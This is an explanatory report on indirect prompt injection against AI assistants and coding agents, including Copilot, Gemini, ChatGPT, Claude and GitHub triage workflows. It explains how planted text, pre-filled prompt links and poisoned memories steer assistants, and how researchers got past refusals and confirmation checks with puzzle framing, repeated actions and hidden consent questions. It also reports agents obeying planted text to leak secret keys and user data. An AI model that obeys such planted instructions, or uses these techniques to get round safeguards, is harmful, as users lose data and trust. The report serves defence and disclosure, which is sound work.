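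### Preparing for 20 intents or 10,000

Chang and colleagues' prices can be used to calculate the cost of a poor forecast. Each optimised string serves one question, so the cost rises in proportion to the number of intents the attacker prepares for. The table compares an attacker who is confident about 20 intents with one who tries to prepare for 10,000.

| | 20 intents | 10,000 intents |
|---|---|---|
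| Cost at $0.21 per intent | $4.20 | $2,100 |
| Cost at $0.76 per intent, the highest price reported | $15.20 | $7,600 |
| Time on one high-end GPU, with an open embedding model | 46 minutes | 16 days |
| Length of a single email with one chunk per intent | about 2,000 words | about 1 million words |
| Coverage if a few intents are very common | 25% | 68% |
| Coverage if all intents are equally common | 0.002% | 1% |

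The row for length assumes chunks of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, the size that worked best in Hu and colleagues' system. Copilot's chunks may be a different size. The last two rows assume that people have a million different intents. The first of these rows also assumes that the r-th most common intent's share of requests is proportional to 1/r, so the second most common intent is half as common as the first. Neither row's assumptions come from data on assistants, and the truth could lie anywhere between the two rows.

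If a few intents are very common, the first 20 cost $4.20 and cover a quarter of all requests. The other 9,980 cost nearly $2,096 and add 43 percentage points, so each additional point costs almost 300 times as much. Length is a more serious obstacle than price. An email of 2,000 words is long but unremarkable, while a million words would have to be spread over hundreds of emails.

If all intents are equally common, an attacker who prepares for 10,000 of them covers only 1% of requests, so an untargeted attack is hardly worth attempting. The attacker would do better to learn what a particular person works on.

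An attacker can also reuse this preparation to some extent. Chang and colleagues found that a string made for one malicious text also made other malicious texts more similar to the same question, raising similarity from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76. An attacker could prepare strings for the 20 most common intents once and attach them to different instructions later, as long as the target's embedding model stayed the same.

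### Rerankers and obedience

Chang and colleagues did not test their attack on systems with a reranker, a second model that reorders the initial search results, or with hybrid search, which combines embeddings with word matching. Either could have weakened the attack. Sung and colleagues' main system used hybrid search and still let most planted documents through, although their study did not test what happened after retrieval. When Hu and colleagues added a reranker to their system, the attack's success rate fell only from 88% to 78%.

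In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on a simulated shopping assistant. In each attack, the attacker edits a product's description to make the assistant recommend it. The assistant retrieved ten products, reranked them and passed the best five to a language model. In the main test, each targeted product ranked tenth before the attacker edited its description, so it was already fairly relevant to the shopper's query.

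One attack added the same fixed command to every product description. The command diluted the description, so only 59% of the products stayed in the top ten, and the assistant recommended the product in about 15% of cases. The best attack used text that tended to repeat the shopper's query. It kept 95% of products in the top ten and led to a recommendation in about 54% of cases, slightly more than when the researchers skipped the search and gave the description directly to the model. The reranker therefore provided little protection against an attacker who knew the query. Yin and colleagues tested only one small model, Qwen3-8B, which they chose partly because it is easy to manipulate, so the percentages are weak evidence about stronger assistants.

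Chang and colleagues' results on how often models obeyed the attacker have a similar limit, because they come from GPT-4o and its smaller version, both released in 2024. Even GPT-4o's own rate varied greatly by task. In their optimised attacks, it emailed a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92–98% of runs, but gave the attacker's fixed answer to a question in only 2–16%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model would complete anything that looked like routine email work.

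The 2026 results described earlier are just as uneven, with success rates from zero to about half. The tests differ too much in their tasks and models to give a single rate for the assistants people use now, so it remains unclear how often correctly predicting a user's question would lead to a successful attack.

An attacker who only wants to plant a false answer may succeed more easily, because the text doesn't need to contain a command that the model could refuse. Hu and colleagues' passages led a range of models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to give the attacker's answer 86–92% of the time.

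## Gemini: hidden instructions that wait for "yes" or "thanks"

EchoLeak only required the user to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email. Google's assistant, Gemini, had a safeguard against such attacks. If it read outside text such as an email, it would not use its most sensitive tools in the same turn (one message from the user and the assistant's response). Security researchers bypassed this with hidden instructions that take effect only when the user sends another message, a technique known as delayed tool invocation. The attacker then has to predict the user's reply as well as the opening request.

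### Moving the action to a later turn

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, described the technique in 2024 in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog. In his tests, hidden instructions could make Gemini call its tools for flights, hotels and YouTube at once, but not the tool that opened the user's emails and documents. The safeguard covered only the turn in which Gemini read the untrusted text, so an attack could work as follows:

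1. The user asks Gemini to read something that contains the attacker's text.
2. The text doesn't ask for a sensitive tool. It leads Gemini to include a conditional instruction in its answer, such as to take a certain action if the user says a certain word.
3. The answer becomes part of the conversation, which Gemini reads again at each turn.
4. The user says the word. Gemini has read no new outside text in this turn, so the safeguard doesn't apply, and Gemini treats the action as something the user wants.

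In Rehberger's first test, any new request triggered the hidden instructions, so the attacker had to predict only that the conversation would continue. On the next turn, Gemini searched the user's files for a document about cats and printed it in the chat. This did little harm because Google had already blocked attackers from sending data out through image addresses. Rehberger warned that the technique would be more serious if Gemini gained tools that could write as well as read.

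Gemini later gained a tool that stores facts about a user and recalls them in other conversations. In February 2025, Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* that an attacker could use it to store false information. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that began with hidden instructions, and asked for a summary. Gemini wrote a normal summary, added the conditional instruction, and ended by offering to tell him more about Einstein. When he accepted, Gemini stored the false claims that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

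The trigger words were "yes", "sure" and "no", so users could set off the attack by either accepting or declining the closing question's offer to tell them more. They could avoid the attack by ignoring the question or by noticing the conditional instruction, which was visible in the summary. Gemini also showed a notice when it saved a memory.

### Instructions in a calendar invitation

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) extended the technique to the physical world. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asks something like "what are my next events?", Gemini reads the title along with the real events. If the victim then says thanks, Gemini opens the windows in their home, turns on the boiler or joins a Zoom call with the camera on.

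Gemini's design should have prevented a calendar entry from controlling a window. Only a central model, the orchestrator, can start the specialised agents that carry out tasks, and these agents don't share their working text. But the orchestrator has to see each agent's output, and the calendar agent's output included the event title containing the attacker's conditional instruction. The instruction therefore reached the orchestrator, which could start the agent for home appliances.

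For the appliances, the triggers were "thank you", "thanks", "sure" and "great". In other attacks, such as one that deleted a calendar event, the trigger was any English word of more than two letters. One attack used both the victim's opening request and their reply. A first invitation made Gemini build a web address from the victim's meeting titles whenever the victim asked about the calendar. A second made Gemini open that address when the victim said thanks, which sent the titles to the attacker.

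The study presents all 14 of its scenarios as demonstrated, but it takes one of them, false memories, from Rehberger's work. It also describes phishing and a self-spreading email worm only as extensions of attacks the researchers carried out.

The earlier model of the odds needs another factor for attacks like these:

P = C(k) × r × q × o

where q is the chance that the user gives a trigger reply before the conversation ends. If each reply has a chance t of containing a trigger, and the user sends n replies, then

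q = 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ

If a fifth of replies contain a word of thanks, the chance that at least one does is 20% when the user replies once and 67% when the user replies five times. Like the earlier weekly estimate, this treats each reply as independent, so it probably overstates the chance. If almost any word works as the trigger, t is close to 1, and the main uncertainty is whether the user replies at all. Many people who ask for the day's meetings presumably read the answer and don't reply.

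No one has measured q. Nassi and colleagues ran all their tests on their own accounts, so the person who thanked Gemini knew what would happen next.

### Disagreement about likelihood

Google rated the memory attack as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual could still be significant, because false memories might influence later conversations and decisions. He thought getting someone to continue a conversation was "probably not that difficult", and he expected the attack to become more likely as assistants' answers grew longer, because users would find it harder to spot an instruction inside them.

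The calendar study reached almost the opposite rating. Nassi and colleagues adapted a method for assessing security risks in cars and judged 13 of their 14 scenarios "very likely". After accounting for possible damage, they rated four scenarios as critical risks, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. That puts 10 of 14, or 71%, at high to critical, but the paper gives the figure as 73%. The researchers may have counted the Zoom attack twice, since they carried it out through both an invitation and an email.

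These ratings are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed. The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each marked from 0 to 3: the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, how often an opportunity arises, and how much the user has to do. An attack that relies on a frequent request, such as asking for one's next meetings, gets a 2 for the last factor, and one that relies on a rare request gets a 1. That difference changes the average by only a sixth of a point. The phishing scenario scored 0 on this factor because the victim has to type in personal details, but it was still rated "likely".

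Averaging is the wrong way to combine conditions that must all hold. An attack that needs few resources and no expertise will still fail if the user never says the trigger word. None of the six factors measures how often Gemini obeyed the planted text.

Nassi and colleagues also argue that their attack is close to zero-click, because the average person checks meetings or emails several times a day. They give no data on how often people check, and the attack requires the person to ask Gemini about their calendar rather than just look at it. The invitation must also reach the calendar, which depends on the user's settings. But the researchers expect most people to keep the default, and they note that a colleague or spouse would usually count as a known sender.

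Part of the disagreement is about what "likely" means. Nassi and colleagues assessed how easy an attack would be to carry out, whereas Google's rating may have reflected how often it expected anyone to try, so both could be right. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* described indirect prompt injection as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against. On the study's website, Nassi, Cohen and Yair say the belief that such attacks are impractical comes from a decade of research on fooling image classifiers, which often required expensive hardware and full access to the model. An attack by invitation requires neither, so the past rarity of such attacks is weak evidence that they will stay rare.

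In its formal statement about the calendar study, Google called the scenarios theoretical, though the researchers had recorded them on video in the live product. Google also said it had made fixing them a high priority.

### A check on what "yes" refers to

The researchers reported the calendar attacks in February 2025. By June, Gemini asked users to confirm some risky actions, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025). In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three it found and asks whether to go ahead. Google was also introducing classifiers, separate models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them before Gemini answers.

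Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the calendar study, then tested the new defences for his employer, the security company SafeBreach. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that he hid the text in phone notifications, which Gemini can read aloud on Android. The attack could come through any app that shows messages, such as WhatsApp or Slack, or through ordinary text messages. But Gemini refused every time the text told it to open the window once the user said "yes" or "thanks".

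Yair worked out the probable reason by trial and error. Gemini opened the window if the user asked for it directly, or if the planted text made Gemini ask whether the user wanted it open and the user said yes. He concluded that the check compared the user's latest message with Gemini's latest output, and allowed the action only if the two together made sense as permission. Google has not published how the check works, so this is an inference from Gemini's behaviour.

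If Yair was right, the check made it harder for the attacker to predict a reply that would work. Previously, any reply could work, even "no", because the attacker chose what each word would trigger. With the check, the user had to agree to a question about the action itself, and a user who heard such a question unexpectedly would probably refuse.

To get past the check, Yair made the conversation in Gemini's record differ from the one the user heard. In one version, Gemini asked about the window in Chinese and then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. A user who didn't speak Chinese might take the first sentence for a glitch and say yes to the second. Another version used a kind of link that Gemini did not read aloud. The question about the window appeared on the screen as the text of a link, while Gemini apologised aloud for an error and asked whether the user was still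 there. In both versions, the check found a question about the window followed by a "yes".

The hidden question also worked on features other than windows. In the earlier study, delayed instructions had failed to make Gemini save memories or schedule recurring actions, which suggests that Google guarded those features more strictly. The hidden question, which imitated consent more convincingly, made Gemini store a false name for the user and schedule a daily task to read out recent messages at 8 pm.

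### Choosing the question to get the answer

Predicting what someone will say next is hard in an open conversation, as Adobe's logs showed. Delayed tool invocation avoids most of this difficulty because the attacker can also write what the assistant says. A yes-or-no question reduces the plausible replies to a few words, and some questions reduce them further. A user might say no to "Would you like to learn more?", but the only natural answer to "Are you there?" is yes.

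Voice makes the user's reply even more predictable. SafeBreach points out that Gemini opens the microphone after reading a question aloud, so the user only has to speak. A question at the end of a written summary is easy to ignore, but silence after a spoken one feels like a failure to answer. Spoken replies are also likely to be short, although none of these studies tested that.

Voice also makes it harder to notice a problem. SafeBreach expects people to have notifications read to them mainly when their hands are busy, for example while driving, so they would not see a question that appeared only on the screen. The silent-link trick would be much weaker in a text chat, where the user reads the same words that the check examines.

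An attacker who controls Gemini's answer can have it announce an invented message from someone the victim trusts, but would normally need to know or guess a name. Yair also removed this need. Gemini had already loaded the victim's real notifications by the time the hidden text took effect, so Yair had the hidden text instruct Gemini to use the first real sender's name it found. The attacker could send the same message to millions of people, and each would hear a name they knew.

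### How the opening requests compare

A delayed attack still depends on the user's opening request, which the attacker usually cannot trigger. The table compares the user requests and replies that the attacks on Gemini relied on.

| Attack, by date of publication | Opening request | Reply that sets off the action |
|---|---|---|
| Email, 2024 | Read this email | Any new request |
| Document, February 2025 | Summarise this document | "Yes", "sure" or "no" |
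| Calendar invitation, August 2025 | What are my next events? | "Thanks", "sure", "great" or, in some cases, almost any word |
| Calendar invitation, January 2026 | Am I free on Saturday? | None |
| Notification, June 2026 | Read my notifications | "Yes", after a question the user does not understand or hear |

Requests about a calendar or notifications suit an attacker because the topic of the planted text hardly matters. EchoLeak's email had to resemble the employee's question, but answering a question about the coming week requires that week's events, whatever their titles. If the invitation is on the calendar for the right dates, r should be close to 1 without headings or optimised strings.

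The two requests differ in timing. An attacker chooses the date of a calendar invitation, which can sit in the calendar for weeks until the user asks about that day. A notification lasts only until the user clears it, but a new message gives people a reason to ask for their notifications, so it may partly prompt the request the attack depends on. No one has published how often people make either request to Gemini, so C(k) is as uncertain as q.

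The attack from January 2026 shows that the user's opening request is sometimes enough to trigger hidden instructions. Researchers at the security company Miggo put instructions in the description of a calendar event. Android Authority reports that when the user asked about Saturday, Gemini summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, wrote the summary into a new event that the attacker could see, and told the user that the time was free. Google had already dealt with the flaw when the report came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). The attack may have needed no further reply from the user because every step took place within the calendar and Gemini never had to use another agent.

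### What Google changed

Google changed what a user's reply could authorise. Under the original safeguard, anything the user said in a later turn could allow a sensitive tool to run. The new check apparently accepted a "yes" only as the answer to a question about the specific action, so an attacker could no longer rely on the user saying "thanks". None of the defences Google describes tries to make users' replies less predictable, and it is hard to see how one could, since people will keep saying "yes" to questions and "thanks" for answers.

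The check was weak because the attacker could still write the question. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a proposal for safer confirmations, argues more generally that a defence that relies on the model for evidence of the user's wishes already lets the attacker influence the decision. A confirmation would be harder to forge if ordinary software wrote it from the details of the pending action and displayed it outside the chat. The user could still approve it without reading it, but the attacker could not replace it with a question about something else.

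Yair reported the new attacks on 17 August 2025, the month the calendar study appeared. Nassi and colleagues had estimated that an attacker facing a full set of defences would need a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months of work. Yair got past a new check by experimenting with the product from the outside. His success doesn't refute the estimate, because Google had not adopted exactly the defences they proposed. Even for a fully defended assistant, the researchers left the score for user interaction unchanged. They expected defences to make attacks harder to write, but not to change how often users gave the reply an attack needed.

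On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped both the notification attacks and the delayed use of tools. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real users, and noted that the fix is on Google's servers, so users don't need to install an update. Users can avoid the risk altogether by stopping Gemini from reading their notifications.

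The fix blocks the planted text before the user replies, so in the formula it lowers the chance that Gemini obeys the text but doesn't change q. It also has to recognise the text after an adaptive attacker rewrites it. Gavish (2026), who works on Google's AI security team, explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google generates variants of each newly discovered attack and retrains its classifiers on them. Gavish also writes that indirect prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone. Confirmations and limits on combining tools follow fixed rules, which engineers can change faster than they can retrain a model.

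## "Summarize with AI" buttons and other prompts written by someone else

The attacks on Copilot and Gemini worked only after the user asked something suitable. An attacker can avoid this delay by writing the request and getting the user to click on it. Many websites already have buttons that open an AI assistant and prompt it to summarise the page.

### How a link carries a request

A web address can contain text, as the address of a search results page usually contains the search. Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok accept prompts this way. When someone clicks such a link, the assistant's site opens with the prompt from the address already filled in. The assistant treats the text as the user's own request, so it can draw on the user's past chats, saved memories and connected accounts.

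The user has little reason to be suspicious. The link leads to the assistant's real site, so checking the domain doesn't expose the problem. The prompt often begins with the task named on the button and puts the extra instructions after it, so a person who reads only the first few words sees what they expected. People who often click an assistant's own suggestions may also have learned to treat such clicks as harmless, although anyone can write a link. This reasoning relies on assumptions about users' habits, because none of the companies that reported these attacks measured how many people read a pre-filled prompt before sending it.

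### Businesses that asked assistants to remember them

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using these buttons to promote themselves. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to change an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. A typical prompt was an instruction to summarize an article and remember the site as a trusted source on its subject. The most aggressive prompts also included a paragraph of marketing copy.

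Every sender was a real business, and one of them sold security products. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website. Some plugins do the same job. The tools are marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory", so some of their users may have thought of this as ordinary promotion, like trying to rank higher in search results.

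Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many people clicked the links or had their assistant's memory changed. It says that the effects varied by assistant and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour in Copilot that people had reported earlier. A demonstration with an invented website shows an assistant saving the site as a trusted source, but not whether its later answers changed. The examples of serious harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. However, the count would exclude any button whose link never appeared in an email.

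A company that writes the request doesn't need to predict it, but it still has to predict what the user will ask later. Being remembered as an authority on event planning helps the company only if the user later asks about events. The subject is easy to guess because people who see the button are already reading a page about it. The instruction also stays in memory, so the user has more time to ask a relevant question. If someone makes ten requests a week and 1% of them concern the subject, it will come up about five times a year. The stored instruction could influence the answer each time, whereas the system would have to retrieve a planted email again for each question.

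### One-click data theft

Varonis, which sells data security software, has used similar links to steal data. Its *Reprompt*, first published in January 2026, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. Copilot ran the linked prompt as soon as the page loaded. To avoid sending data out, Copilot usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive information from the address first. Varonis got past the refusals by presenting the task as a puzzle. The removal applied only to the first attempt, so the prompt told Copilot to do everything twice.

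The prompt also told Copilot to follow any instructions it found at the attacker's address. The attacker's server could then send a series of requests, such as for the user's location and a summary of their last conversation. The original prompt did not reveal what the attacker planned to take, and closing the chat did not stop the theft. Microsoft patched the flaw, which did not affect the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

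Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that did affect the business version, through its page for searching company data. Copilot treated the text in a search link as instructions as well as search terms. The link's prompt told Copilot to find an email and put its title, which may contain a login code, into the web address of an image. Copilot turned such image code into harmless text only after finishing the answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The page accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was Bing, whose image search fetches outside addresses on request. EchoLeak had used a Microsoft Teams service for the same purpose.

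Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw as critical and states that no one had exploited it and that customers did not need to act. The notice gives it 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale. It would have scored 7.5 without the click, because the scale gives a lower score when an attack needs the user to do something.

Varonis found another one-click attack on Copilot Personal. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), an ordinary link only filled the input box, and the user had to press Enter. *Reprompt* had described linked prompts as running at once, and neither report explains the difference. But an undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run the prompt without the user pressing Enter. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's explanation of why such an attack would not work. If the user had connected a Gmail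 account, the prompt could read whole emails and send out their contents. Varonis told Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches in August 2026.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports a similar flaw in Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software. Varonis needed few or no tricks to get past Rovo's safeguards. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw.

When the attacker writes the request, the chance that the user clicks replaces C(k) and r in the earlier formula. The attack still depends on o, the chance that the model obeys. Varonis shows that all four attacks worked but gives no success rates, so these reports don't provide an estimate of o.

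### Relying on "summarise this page"

An attacker can also do without a link and rely on the user to ask for a summary. *ChatGPhish*, published by the security company Permiso in May 2026, tested this with a Firefox command that sends the current page to ChatGPT to be summarised. Permiso ended a software project's description on GitHub with instructions on what every summary had to include. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, followed by a false alert about a new device on the user's account. The alert contained a working link to a site of the attacker's choice, and nothing marked it as coming from the page.

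In other versions, the answer included a QR code, which moves the user to a phone and away from the computer's protections, or an image that revealed the user's IP address to the attacker when it loaded. The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that Permiso built. Permiso blames the way ChatGPT displays links and images from untrusted pages, not Firefox.

Here the user makes the request, so the attacker has to predict it. A request for a summary is among the easiest to predict, and the subject of the page hardly matters. An assistant that receives the whole page will read the planted text, so r is close to 1, as it was for calendar invitations. C(k) becomes the share of visitors who ask for a summary. That share may be small, since many people presumably just read the page, but one page can reach every visitor who does ask.

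OpenAI could not reproduce the issue in Permiso's first report. It labelled a second, more detailed report "not applicable", then later marked it as a duplicate of a report it already had. Permiso's timeline ends on 29 May and lists no fix.

The two kinds of attack need different defences. A user who avoids links from strangers would still be exposed to ChatGPhish, because they click a command in their own browser. Removing hidden instructions from web pages would not have stopped the first step of Reprompt, because its instructions arrived as the user's request. Copilot Personal was vulnerable to both kinds. Varonis attacked it with a link and also with a page that made it save a false memory when the user asked for a summary. Rehberger's memory attack on Gemini had needed a further reply from the user.

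### Attacks on a vendor's own suggestions

Permiso relied on a ready-made command without changing it. An attacker might do more damage by altering a product's suggested prompts, or by planting text in documents that an assistant uses to generate them. Adobe's assistant, for example, writes follow-up questions partly from the documents it used for its last answer. A planted document might lead such an assistant to suggest a question that retrieves more of the attacker's text, or even to suggest a harmful action. If the user clicked the suggestion, the assistant would treat it as the user's own request.

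A brief search of research papers and recent news found no demonstration of either attack, which is only weak evidence that none exists. The closest precedent is SafeBreach's work on Gemini, in which hidden text determined the question that the user then answered. ChatGPhish suggests another possible attack, which Permiso did not test. If an assistant shows working links taken from a page, an attacker could make one look like a suggested prompt and have it open a pre-filled prompt.

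Even a suggestion that no one has tampered with gives attackers the exact wording that many users will send. If the suggestion is fixed, the vendor also knows the wording, so it can test the prompt against planted text before release and decide in advance what the assistant may do in response. Summarising a page does not require saving memories, reading email or loading images from other sites. If Copilot had blocked memory changes during summaries, the poisoned page could not have planted its false memory. Blocking outside images would have stopped Permiso's QR codes and tracking, though not a false alert in plain text. Such limits are harder to apply to requests that users type, or to suggestions that a model writes for each user, because the assistant first has to work out what the user wants.

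### Showing the prompt before it runs

The simplest remedy is to show the user a linked prompt before the assistant runs it. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes how a link could open Anthropic's desktop app and send a prompt immediately, without this step. The prompt then appeared in the conversation, but the app hid all but the first lines of a long message behind a "show more" button, so an attacker could put a harmless request at the top and the real instructions further down. Anthropic changed the app so that a link only fills the input box and the user has to send the prompt.

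This remedy works only if the box shows the whole prompt. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reported that links to Claude's website could include instructions inside HTML tags that Claude read but the input box did not display. The user might see only a word like "Summarize", according to Hackread's *Study*. Anthropic has fixed this flaw too, but a user can still press Enter without reading a fully visible prompt. A label stating that the prompt came from an outside link would be harder to overlook than a sentence in the middle of a long paragraph. Rovo showed no such label when Varonis tested it.

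### Limiting what a linked prompt can do

Limits on a linked prompt protect users who don't read it. Varonis advises vendors to treat these prompts as untrusted throughout the exchange, including when the assistant repeats an action or follows up on an earlier one. A safeguard that covered repeated actions would have stopped Reprompt's trick of doing everything twice. A stricter option would be to block access to email and memory in any conversation that starts from a link, but this would inconvenience people who use links as shortcuts for their own routine tasks.

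The limits would have to last for the whole conversation. In Oasis Security's test, the linked prompt at first only made Claude draw a picture, but it also told Claude to make any program it wrote later connect to the attacker's computer. When the user then asked for a program, Claude included the connection. The app might ask for permission to write the file, but the user would expect that question and have good reason to agree, having just asked for the program. The attacker therefore didn't have to guess the user's first request, but did have to guess a later one to get past the confirmation. That is a safe guess for programmers, but this version of the attack also required an add-on that gives Claude access to the user's files.

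### Asking before memory changes

Some proposed defences for an assistant's memory depend on who asked for the change. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) proposes that an assistant save something only if the user asks for it in their own typed query, separately from any document. This rule is a sensible defence against a poisoned page, but a pre-filled prompt would probably pass, because it arrives where the user's query belongs. *MemSentry* (2026) gives each source a trust score: 0 for an unverified outsider, 0.5 for a verified outsider and 1 for a verified insider. A linked prompt that runs in an employee's account could score 0 or 1, depending on whether the software records that the text came from a link. Recording this should be easy, since the assistant's own site reads the text from the link's address.

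If an assistant asks the user before any change to memory, it doesn't have to work out who made the request. Someone who only wanted a summary would probably be surprised to be asked whether to remember a company as a trusted source, and a short question is easier to check than a long prompt. Ordinary software should write the question, to prevent an attacker from disguising it the way SafeBreach did with Gemini. The question would also have to be rare enough that people don't approve it automatically, which may be difficult for an assistant that saves memories often.

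Microsoft advises users to review the memories their assistant has saved and delete any they don't recognise. It also suggests that organisations search their email for assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source", though an attacker who expects this search can use other words.

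## Coding agents: standard repository workflows and invented package names

The attacks described so far depended on predicting what a person would ask, answer or click. With coding agents, which write and run software, an attacker can often predict what the agent will do instead. Many projects run an agent on every bug report they receive, and an outsider can look up exactly what it will read. Models also recommend software packages that don't exist, and they often repeat the same invented name when someone asks the same question.

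### An agent that reads every bug report

Most open-source projects keep their code in a public folder, or repository, on GitHub. Anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or make a request, or open a pull request to propose a change to the code. Sorting these takes time, so some maintainers now leave the first pass, known as triage, to an AI agent. The agent runs in GitHub Actions, a service that starts a workflow whenever a chosen event occurs, such as someone opening an issue.

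Microsoft (2026) describes the same pattern across vendors. The workflow puts text from the event, some of it written by outsiders, into the model's prompt, and other software then acts on the output.

In an open-source project, the file that defines the workflow is usually public, so an attacker can read which event starts the agent, which tools it has and which credentials it can access. C(k) and r in the earlier formula are then both close to 1, and the result depends almost entirely on o, the chance that the model obeys. The attacker can estimate o by running the same workflow on a copy of the repository.

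In December 2025, the security company Aikido reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies had vulnerable workflows of this kind. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes one case in detail, the repository for Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. Its triage workflow put each issue's title and text into the prompt. The agent could view, edit and comment on issues, and it had access to keys for Gemini and Google Cloud. Aikido wrote a test issue about a broken login button and added a step telling the agent to replace the issue's text with the secret keys. The agent did so. Aikido ran the test on a private copy with dummy credentials, but in the real repository anyone could have read the result. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

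Aikido disguised the extra step as an addition to GEMINI.md, a file of standing instructions for Gemini CLI. The file has the same name in every project, so an attacker can imitate an addition to it without knowing what it contains. Aikido did not report a test without the disguise, so it is unclear how much the disguise helped.

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have safer defaults. Their GitHub workflows run only if the person triggering them has permission to change the repository. One setting removes this limit in Claude Code, while in Codex someone would have to weaken a second safeguard as well. Daelman calls the Claude Code setting "extremely dangerous". In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger a workflow with this setting could almost always obtain a privileged credential. The attack worked even when the workflow did not put the issue's text into the prompt, because Claude looked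 it up itself.

But triage means handling messages from strangers, so a project that wants it has a good reason to change the default. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's own example triage workflow had the risky setting switched on, although Anthropic's documentation warned about it.

### From an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is a coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that used Claude Code to triage GitHub issues. They allowed any GitHub user to trigger it, put the issue's title into the prompt and let Claude run commands. Adnan Khan (2026) reported in *Clinejection* that a title worded as an error message could make Claude install a package containing an attacker's code. This worked in every attempt on Khan's copy of the repository.

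Cline had restricted the triage workflow's permissions, so it had access to few secrets. But workflows on a repository's main branch share a cache, which stores files so that they don't have to be downloaded again, and any of these workflows can write to it. Cline's release workflow ran every night at about 2 am UTC, used files from this cache, and had the credentials for publishing Cline. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the old files, replace them with malicious ones, and wait for the nightly release. The attack therefore relied on predicting that the agent would read the issue and that the release would run on schedule.

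Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the triage workflow the same day. It also stopped using the cache for releases and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. (npm is the registry from which people install JavaScript packages, including Cline's command-line tool.)

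On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of the command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that this version was available for about eight hours. It affected developers who installed or updated the tool during that time. The token did not cover Cline's extension for code editors.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had described. Several nightly releases failed between 31 January and 3 February, with signs that someone had poisoned the cache, possibly using a tool Khan had published. The triage agent was the most obvious way in, but Khan could not confirm that the intruder had used it.

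### Which parts were standard configuration

Prompt injection was only one of six things that the attack needed.

| What the attack needed | Where it came from | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers can start the agent | A setting that is off by default but on in Anthropic's triage example | A maintainer's approval before each run |
| The agent reads their text | The purpose of triage | Giving up automatic triage |
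| The model obeys the text | Prompt injection | No complete fix |
| The agent can run commands | The tools that Cline chose | Tools that only read and label issues |
| Poisoned files reach the release workflow | The cache that GitHub workflows share | Releases that do not use the cache |
| Credentials for test versions can publish real ones | The rules of npm and the extension marketplaces | Separate accounts and package names for test versions |

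Khan recommends changes to the last three. None of them depends on whether the model recognises an attack.

Keeping the default settings would not always have protected a repository. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker take over any repository that used the Claude Code workflow. The workflow's permission check trusted automated accounts whatever their permissions (Underhill, 2026, *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*). An attacker could create such an account and use it to open an issue, which the workflow then treated as coming from someone trusted.

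A flaw in a shared workflow can also harm many projects at once. Anthropic's own repository for the Claude Code workflow ran the vulnerable version. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, an attacker who took over the repository could have poisoned code that thousands of other projects load. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days of RyotaK's report in January. RyotaK also reported that attackers had already exploited variants of the related configuration mistakes.

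GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) gives a more restrictive template for triage. The agent has permission only to read issues, and its output can only add a label from a list of seven and post a comment. An injected instruction could still make the agent mislabel an issue or post something misleading. But unlike Cline's agent, it could not run commands, so an attacker would have no obvious way to reach the cache.

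### Package names that models invent

Programmers install much of their code as packages from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. When someone asks a model for a program, the answer often names packages to install, and sometimes one of them doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails. But anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can therefore ask models ordinary coding questions, note the package names they invent and publish malware under those names, which security researchers call slopsquatting. If a model later suggests one of the names to a developer who installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

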